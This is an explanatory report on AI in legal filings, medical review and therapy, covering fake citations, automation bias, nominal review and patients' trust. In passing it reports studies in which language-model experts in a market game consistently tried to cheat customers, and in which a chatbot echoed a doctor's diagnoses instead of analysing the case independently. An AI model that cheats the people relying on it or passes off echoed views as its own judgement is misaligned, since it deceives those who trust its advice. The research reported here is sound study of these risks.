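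The problem may already be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI for the decline, and told Robert there were not that many cases, "all things considered". The recent figures could still rise as he finds more decisions, and some judges may no longer comment on fakes. But the number fell while AI use in court filings was growing, which suggests the typical AI-drafted filing has become more reliable.

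Courts can usually correct a fake citation. Charlotin's database lists 29 decisions from 3 to 22 April 2026 that involved people representing themselves, and 21 of them ended in a warning, a reprimand or no recorded penalty. But two people lost their cases. An Oregon court dismissed a challenge to a decision by the state's utility regulator because of invented citations, and a federal court in California dismissed a claim against Wells Fargo with prejudice, which means it cannot be filed again.

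A bad argument can do more harm than a made-up case, because nobody can expose it by looking up a case number. A judge in Washington state described one filing, probably written by a chatbot, that accurately cited law irrelevant to the dispute, according to Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*. People without a lawyer may not notice that a chatbot has left out their best argument, and an appeal court will often refuse to hear an argument that they did not raise at trial.

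Lawyers make these mistakes too. In the English case of Ayinde, a legal team suing the London borough of Haringey cited five cases that did not exist. Regan (2025) points out in *The insider* that nobody established where they came from, though suspicion fell on AI. The High Court held a hearing in May 2025 on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025). In June, the court set out lawyers' duties when they use AI for research and referred the lawyers involved to their regulators instead of starting contempt proceedings. In a second case that the court decided at the same time, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI.

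If a lawyer makes a mistake, a court can fine her or refer her to a regulator, and her client can find another lawyer and perhaps claim on the first one's insurance. A person who represents herself bears any penalty herself. By March 2026, American courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people over their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

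### Two "robot lawyers"

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of never testing whether its documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, and of hiring no lawyers to check them. An order the FTC approved in January 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that it performs like a real lawyer without evidence. The order shows that DoNotPay had no basis for saying its documents were as good as a lawyer's, but not that they were worse. If a subscriber lost a legal claim because of a faulty document, a notice about the settlement would not restore it.

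In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, an English business, as the country's first law firm to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software writes letters, fills in court forms and prepares for trial.

In May 2026 Garfield helped a freelance HR consultant win a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court, hiring a human barrister to present her case. She recovered £7,000 for about £400 in fees and defeated a counterclaim, while her opponent paid for a solicitor and a barrister, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). The firm says it has handled more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, as Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK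 first* (2026) reports. That averages around £830 per claim, and few people would hire a solicitor to recover so little. The totals don't show how many clients lost, or whether they would have done better on their own, but the service is reaching disputes that lawyers mostly ignore.

The work suits AI partly because the rules are narrow. In a typical debt claim, the court needs to know what the parties agreed, whether the claimant did the work, when payment was due and how much is still owed. The SRA also required that the software be unable to propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. Small claims also carry less financial risk because the loser does not usually have to pay for the winner's lawyers.

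Garfield takes no step until the client approves it. Her approval protects her against wrong facts and steps she doesn't want, because she knows when she sent the invoice and whether she is willing to sue a customer. It protects her less against legal errors, which she may not recognise, so she depends on the firm's supervision to catch them. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

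Insurance works unusually well for debt claims, because money is all the client wanted. If a botched claim loses her the £7,000 she was owed, a £7,000 payment puts her almost exactly where she should have been. An insurer cannot do the same for someone who pleaded guilty to a crime he did not commit.

The regulator has already authorised AI for work where this is less true. In February 2026 it approved LawFairy, which uses AI to analyse people's eligibility for visas and citizenship, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). LawFairy answers to the same regulator as Garfield, and a visa applicant can check its facts about her as easily as Garfield's clients can. But a wrong answer could lead her to let her permission to stay expire, and the firm's insurance could not restore it. Such a system can reasonably tell someone which visas to look into, but it should not tell her that she has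 no grounds to appeal against removal unless a lawyer sees the case before the deadline passes.

### What if there is no lawyer?

For many people, the alternative to AI is no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer use cheap AI tools, but she calls it a scandal that the tools have damaged so many of their cases.

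People without lawyers are using AI to draft lawsuits. Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer rose from a long-term average of about 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in 2025, according to Thubron, in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. In a sample of complaints, a detector flagged more than 18 per cent of those from 2026 as probably containing AI-written text. AI use may be even more common in state courts. Stanford researchers found signs of it in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

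AI can help more people win in court even if it doesn't improve their chances of winning. Hindustan Times describes two unpublished American papers that found large increases in filings by self-represented people using AI, but no apparent change in their win rates, which remain low. Law360 reports that federal filings by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose by 62 per cent between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 1,620 people now sue for every 1,000 who did before. If 5 per cent win in both years, the number of winners rises from 50 to 81. If AI brought the extra 620 people to court, it has helped 31 of them win who would otherwise have got nothing.

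It has also led to 589 more people losing their cases. Some of them have only wasted their time, but others will owe money, particularly where the loser pays the winner's costs. An Australian tribunal ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known was hopeless. Losing can also be final, since a person cannot normally sue again over the same dispute. Other people wait longer while judges read the filings. The Washington judge told Law360 that someone who once filed one or two motions can now file "10 motions in 20 minutes".

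AI could improve some people's chances of winning without changing the win rate, because it may strengthen good claims while encouraging more people to bring bad ones. As in medicine, a better study would compare similar people with and without the AI. It should include people who never go to court, since good advice will sometimes be not to sue.

The risk depends heavily on which legal step a person is taking. Suppose someone's deadline to sue is tomorrow and no lawyer can see her before then. If she waits for better advice, she loses the claim. Filing a clumsy claim drafted by a chatbot can preserve her case, and she can usually amend or withdraw it later. Signing a settlement offer, however, is permanent. Taking a week to find advice first keeps her option open and usually does little harm, unless the offer is about to expire.

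Scarce lawyers could therefore do more good by concentrating on the steps that cannot be undone. A legal aid lawyer who might spend 25 hours on one contested case could instead spend an hour with each of 25 people who had done their own drafting with AI and were about to sign a settlement or let an appeal deadline pass. Criminal courts already have a similar safeguard. An American federal judge must question a defendant in open court before accepting a guilty plea, to make sure he understands what he is giving up, but most civil settlements require no such questioning.

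## Does review by a professional make AI decisions safer?

An hour with a lawyer protects someone who is about to sign a settlement only if the lawyer notices what the AI got wrong. She also has to leave alone what it got right. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all and, along the way, wrongly overrules 10 of the 950 correct ones. Whether she helps depends on how many of the 50 she catches:

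| AI errors she catches | AI errors left | Errors she adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 of 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 of 50 | 45 | 10 | 55 |

Without her, the total is 50. If she misses nearly all the cases that the AI misses, her review takes time and leaves patients or clients slightly worse off. Her review also becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the AI made 10 mistakes, and she caught eight of them but still overruled 10 correct decisions, the total would rise from 10 to 12. This is the reason given in the JAMA viewpoint for expecting doctors who can overrule AI to end up making care worse.

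To catch errors, a reviewer usually needs information that the AI lacks. A doctor who phones the patient, for example, may learn of a symptom missing from the AI's summary. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the file, the skill to recognise a bad decision, and the authority to refuse it without trouble from an employer who wants cases cleared quickly. Even then, she adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the AI, for example because she learned the same flawed guideline that shaped its answer.

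### Doctors who follow bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may also lead a reviewer to approve an error that she would never have made herself. Researchers measure this bias by giving doctors AI advice with planted errors and counting how many follow it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

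Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors given those errors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

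Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group did so. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it cannot show how these doctors would have done with no advice.

Citations should make an AI's answers easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

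When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her own answer 23 times out of 25 if she judged that none of the sources supported the AI's. If she thought a source did support it, she kept her own only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign misleading sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, checking that a citation looks relevant is not enough to establish that the answer is right for the patient.

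Showing professionals the AI's reasoning has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not cancel the effect. The form of the explanation seems to matter. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors use such lists every day and may scrutinise them less because the format is familiar.

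Warning doctors when the advice on a particular case may be unreliable looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from 2026, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light rating the reliability of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three models from different families, so it depends on those models noticing the mistake. Planted errors may be easier for another model to spot than errors that several models share.

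These experiments probably exaggerate how often automation bias harms patients, because so much of the advice was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a more accurate system. Pathologists assessed lung samples with the AI's help 5,264 times, and its answer was wrong in 120 of them. The researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong answer, or 0.2 per cent of assessments. The risk to the average patient was therefore low, but about one in ten of the AI's errors still misled a pathologist, and people who use a system that is nearly always right get little practice at questioning it.

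### Does a doctor improve on AI alone?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison, though it is now mostly of historical interest. On six written cases, doctors without GPT-4 scored 74 per cent and doctors who could use it scored 76, a gain that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Many of the doctors had little experience with chatbots, and they did not get the careful prompt that the researchers had written for the AI-only test.

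Newer trials have fixed part of this problem. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the six cases with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The AI compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI improved from 75 to 82 per cent, though a second look at the case might have raised their scores a little anyway. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group's score.

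Other results fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* reports a later trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors using GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than doctors without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In the dermatology study, the published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5 per cent of decisions, while the doctors who had seen its answers were right in 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected some of its errors but replaced more of its correct answers with wrong ones. All the models in these studies are well behind today's best, so it can only be harder now for a doctor to add something by reasoning alone.

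But these were all written cases, so the doctors could not use anything they had seen or heard in person, or learned from knowing a patient for years. The trials are therefore weak evidence about a family doctor who examines her own patient with an AI's suggestions available. They are much closer to the situation of a doctor in a remote office who approves AI decisions from a file, and for that arrangement the results are discouraging.

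### Who should judge first?

It matters whether the professional or the AI judges first, because either can influence the other. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. Going first gave the AI more influence, which helped because its advice was good. The trial did not test planted errors, but the mammogram experiment suggests that the same influence would have worsened the doctors' performance if the advice had been bad.

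A less obvious drawback of letting the doctor go first is that the AI can echo her answers. When the chatbot was given her three diagnoses along with the case, all three appeared in its own list in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. It was told to analyse the case independently, but did not reliably do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same danger, that a model can repeat a clinician's view as though it had reached that view by itself. A doctor who takes this for a second opinion will become more confident without having learned anything.

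The obvious remedy is to have the doctor and the AI answer independently. Software can easily do this by sending the AI the facts of the case without the doctor's conclusions, and hiding the AI's answer until she has recorded hers. If they agree, that is then some evidence that the answer is right, because neither has seen the other's. This takes the doctor longer than reading a finished recommendation, so an organisation that bought the AI to save time will be tempted to skip it.

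### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement by having AI review the professional's work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, checks for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert requires the officer to read a warning before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

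*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool based on GPT-4o. Doctors who did not know which visits had involved AI rated a sample of the records. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This means the tool avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the raters and helped write the paper.

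Penda chose effectively at random which officers got the tool, so the tool is the likely cause of the difference. Some of the apparent improvement in care may be better note-taking, because the raters saw only the written record and AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

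*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI support helped patients in Kenya recover. The trial found better diagnoses but no significant effect on treatment failure. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of those whose officer had the AI and 2.0 per cent of the rest. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in clinics like these, where most patients get better anyway, but a small one is possible.

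In the same trial, officers with the final say often failed to follow good advice, the opposite problem from the radiologists who trusted wrong suggestions. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent sound and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent, and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered 72 per cent of the officers' responses unjustified.

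Penda had met this problem in the first month of the earlier study, when officers with AI Consult left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as officers without it. Managers then coached the officers using it, shared examples of useful alerts and showed each officer how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. Uncorrected problems fell substantially. Officers also found it embarrassing to change course when an alert arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient, so Penda moved the checks earlier in the visit.

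Both studies support using AI to check people's work. A licensing board would also want to know whether the officers made the AI's decisions safer, but neither study can show this because neither included an AI deciding alone.

Doctors do not always copy AI in daily practice, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment. The researchers trained a program to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, and it did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the result would be much the same if they had hardly used them.

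### Do reviewers lose the skill to check?

A doctor who reviews AI decisions well today may do it less well after five years of relying on AI. This loss of a professional's own ability, called deskilling, became a prominent worry in 2025, when Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy in Poland. Experienced doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. That would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations.

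The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of hospitals that went without AI over the same months, and a change in patients, workload or staff could also have lowered the rate. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which accounts for only some of these changes. They concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

A Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

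| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they did not clearly learn from it. This study also used a before-and-after design, so it has some of the same weaknesses. Most of the doctors did only about 100 examinations with AI, perhaps too few to lose a habit, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer afterwards.

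Some evidence even suggests that doctors learn from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors, in which those who had trained with AI later performed better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, interprets another set of colonoscopy data the same way. Each study included so few doctors that nobody can yet say how common deskilling is. In a survey by the American Medical Association (2026), 88 per cent of doctors were concerned about losing skills, but this does not show how many had lost them.

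These studies also don't measure the skill that review depends on, which is noticing what the AI misses while it is on. They tested whether doctors could find growths with it switched off. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes how the two skills could be connected. If software classifies most bone marrow cells, pathologists will see fewer of the ordinary and borderline ones, and may lose the ability to spot its mistakes. A hospital could guard against this by having each pathologist classify some samples unaided every week, which would also show whether their accuracy was declining.

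### Review in 1.2 seconds

A reviewer's skill does not make a decision safer if the reviewer never opens the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, about one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's software flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match the company's list of accepted tests and treatments, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

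Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment of routine claims, and that patients had already been treated when the reviews happened. But the patients could still have to pay for that treatment. They sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to go ahead. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting software replace a clinician's judgement about whether care is medically necessary.

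This was nominal review, in which a professional approves a decision without considering the case. Cigna's doctors had licences, training and the formal power to say no, but at that speed they had no chance to find a reason to do so. An organisation can produce the same result unintentionally by setting a target for cases per hour that leaves no time to read them.

A professional who reviews AI decisions in name only can still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into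 the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in a confusing emergency. Their routine work had given them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, but public accounts concentrated on their errors.

If a doctor approves hundreds of AI decisions a day and one of them kills a patient, the record will show that she could have stopped it. Blaming her may make the next patient less safe, because the company can replace her and give the new doctor the same workload.

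### Before, afterwards or separately

An organisation that wants real review has to decide when it happens and what the reviewer sees. Utah's pilots, for example, start with review before a prescription goes out and later move to review afterwards. Another option is independent double reading, which many European countries use in breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a further opinion settles disagreements. An AI could replace one of the radiologists.

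| Arrangement | What it can prevent | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Harm to this patient | The reviewer follows the AI, or the queue delays treatment |
| Review afterwards | Slow-developing harm, and repeats of the same error | It comes too late for harm that is quick and permanent |
| Independent double reading | Harm to this patient, including errors the reviewer would have accepted if she had seen the AI's answer | Both readers miss the same case |

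Double reading, in which a doctor and the AI judge each case separately and a second doctor settles disagreements, is the best protection against automation bias, but it cannot catch errors that the first doctor and the AI share. Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer, and in 1,000 cases the AI is wrong in 50 and the first doctor in 80. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about four cases. They will disagree on about 122, and a second doctor who gets nine out of ten of those right will leave about 12 errors, for a total of 16. If the first doctor makes half of the same errors as the AI, both will be wrong in 25 cases, and the total will roughly double to 33.

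Having a doctor assess every patient from the start is expensive. A rule requiring it would amount to a ban on AI decisions for people who cannot get a doctor at all. Such a rule makes most sense for decisions that nobody can undo, such as removing an organ, while review afterwards can be enough for prescribing an acne cream.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage and recording how often security staff notice them. A clinic could add known errors to the AI output its doctors review, and block those errors from reaching patients. If the doctors catch only one in ten, the clinic should give them more time and better information, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

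## When does a decision depend on trust in a person?

Some patients would want a doctor even if an AI made no mistakes. A woman deciding whether to stop cancer treatment may want to talk it through with a person, and a father in a custody dispute may want a human judge to hear him. People may defend these wishes with any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would test it | What would follow if it were true |
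|---|---|---|
| People prefer a human | Choices by people who know which is which | Offer a human to those who want one |
| A human relationship improves the result | Trials comparing how people fare with a human and with an AI | Keep a human until AI does as well |
| Only a person can owe the duty, or lend the standing, that the decision needs | Argument about what the duty or standing requires | Keep a human even if AI does as well |

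The American Medical Association writes that physicians provide "the trusted relationship" that helps patients interpret information and make decisions. Patients may well value that relationship, but the AMA offers no evidence that they fare better because of it and no argument that only a physician could provide it.

### Trusting advice you cannot check

Professional advice is a credence good, so clients usually have to take its quality on trust. A patient may never find out that a dishonest dentist put a crown on a tooth that needed only a filling, put a filling in a tooth that needed a crown, or did a filling and charged for a crown.

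*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) models this problem as a market game. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. If experts always choose the right treatment, each visit creates an average value of 6 (10 minus an average cost of 4). A purely selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment, which creates an average of only 3 because half of the problems go unsolved.

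Human experts were more honest, and customers more trusting, than the theory predicts. When the expert was a language model and nobody was liable for failed treatment, customers were less likely to use it. Their caution made sense, because in markets made up entirely of language models, the experts consistently tried to cheat unless instructed to value other people's gains.

Each customer in the game met an expert only once, so no expert could build a reputation. In real life, a reputation works like a bond, a sum of money that someone forfeits by breaking a promise. Suppose an adviser can gain $20,000 by giving a client bad advice, but has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and losing $2 million in future earnings. Cheating would cost her $200,000 on average, ten times what she would gain. The client can therefore rely on her without being able to judge her advice or assuming that she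 is a good person.

However, the bond does not always deter cheating. A professional still gains by cheating if the chance of detection is below 1 per cent, which is quite possible when clients cannot recognise bad advice. She also gains if she has less than $200,000 left to earn before she retires, or if her licensing board usually only reprimands offenders.

Now suppose software gives the same bad advice and its vendor makes the $20,000. The software has no career to lose, so the deterrent depends on what the vendor could lose. If the vendor can settle with the client for $100,000, bad advice costs it $10,000 on average, which is less than it makes. But a large company can have more to lose than any individual. If the scandal would wipe out $10 million in sales, the average cost is $1 million, five times what the human adviser risks.

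A vendor can also repeat the advice. At the same odds, it would advise ten clients on average and make $200,000 before anyone caught it, so the $100,000 settlement would still not deter it. It might also withdraw the product and sell a similar one under another name, which would be harder for a disgraced doctor to do. A regulator could address this by making vendors deposit money that they would forfeit for dishonest advice. So the reputation argument supports making sure someone has enough to lose from dishonest advice, but that person or company need not be the one giving it. Having a great deal to lose also does little to prevent honest mistakes.

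Software may have an advantage here, since a company can publish the goal it has given its system. In one version of Erlei's game, human experts could let a language model act for them and choose its objective. Many told it to maximise the total benefit to expert and customer. When customers could see the objective, the market did better than one with only human experts, but the improvement disappeared when it was hidden. A real company's published goal would be of little use unless someone independent could check it.

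### Do people prefer a human?

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, on topics such as giving up smoking. Some participants believed a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI had, and others that a doctor had worked with an AI. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted them all and a doctor had edited them. Participants who thought only a doctor had written the answers found them more reliable and empathetic, and in the second of the two studies they were more willing to follow the advice. But the differences were small, and about 19 per cent saved a link to the supposed service whether they thought it used doctors or AI.

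In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about emotional experiences. Participants found a reply more supportive if they believed a human had written it, and less so if they suspected that the human had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense because those replies are true only if the writer has those feelings.

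People also tend to choose humans, even though they may like the AI's words better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to an emotional situation, and always gave them a reply from the source they picked. In three studies with imagined situations, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead depended on the quality of the human replies. It was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the second study, where students wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 in the third, where the researchers used selected replies, some from trained crisis responders.

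People differ in how much they trust human professionals. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to judge advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On average, participants found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Participants who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did.

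The preference for humans is modest, since people still chose AI about four times in ten. It is a good reason to tell people whether they are dealing with a human and to offer them one where possible, but not to stop others from using AI. Hiding the AI's role might make its words of sympathy more comforting, but it would deceive the person receiving them.

### Does a human relationship improve the result?

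A patient who ignores good advice because it came from an AI may end up sicker, so trust can affect health as well as comfort. Researchers have studied this most closely in psychotherapy, where many regard the relationship between therapist and patient as part of the treatment. They call it the therapeutic alliance, which means the bond between the two and their agreement about their goals.

According to *Psychotherapy Works*, a pooled analysis of 295 studies and more than 30,000 therapies found a correlation of 0.28 between outcome and the alliance between patient and therapist. The alliance therefore accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Roughly 59 of every 100 patients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 of every 100 other patients. Some of the correlation may arise because patients who are getting better think more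 highly of their therapist. But therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which suggests that the alliance itself helps to some extent. These findings don't show that the therapist has to be human.

Users of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, reported an alliance about as strong as patients usually report with human therapists. In a randomised trial, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders had access to Therabot for eight weeks, while 104 others waited for access. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety. Users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night.

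The trial is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, but it did not compare the chatbot with a therapist. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, or about once for every four users. Heinz concluded that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. A patient can evidently feel a strong bond with a chatbot while clinicians she never meets are correcting it.

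Other evidence on chatbots is mixed. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced depression on average, but the estimate for generative chatbots was too uncertain to establish any benefit.

The most direct test of whether the human source matters is *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), a Swedish trial of a nine-week online course with 263 adults. Four groups received written feedback about once a week. A therapist wrote the feedback for half of these patients. For the other half, an AI wrote it and a psychologist checked every message but never changed one. In each half, the researchers told some patients the true source and misled the others, to separate the effect of having a human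 therapist write the feedback from the effect of believing that one did.

Before treatment, 74 per cent of the people screened thought human feedback would be more credible than AI feedback. But neither the actual source of the feedback nor the source patients were told made a detectable difference to their symptoms or to the alliance they reported. Anxiety scores fell from about 40 to the high 20s on a 68-point scale, and patients with AI feedback finished an estimated 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback.

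This evidence for AI is weaker than it first appears. The trial stopped at 263 patients instead of the planned 480, and the true gap could plausibly be as large as 5.9 points, well above the 3.3 that the researchers had set as acceptable. Many patients also doubted what they had been told about who wrote their feedback. Those promised human feedback averaged 46.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Patients who took the course with no feedback did about as well as everyone else, and if the feedback made little difference, its author could hardly matter much. A weekly note also builds much less of a relationship than years of seeing the same therapist.

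Trials of therapy chatbots mostly involve people with mild or moderate problems and often exclude those at high risk, as *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested how models respond to more dangerous symptoms, such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. When a user wrote that he knew he was dead, none of the language models told him he was alive. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80 per cent of the time overall, and five commercial therapy bots about half the time.

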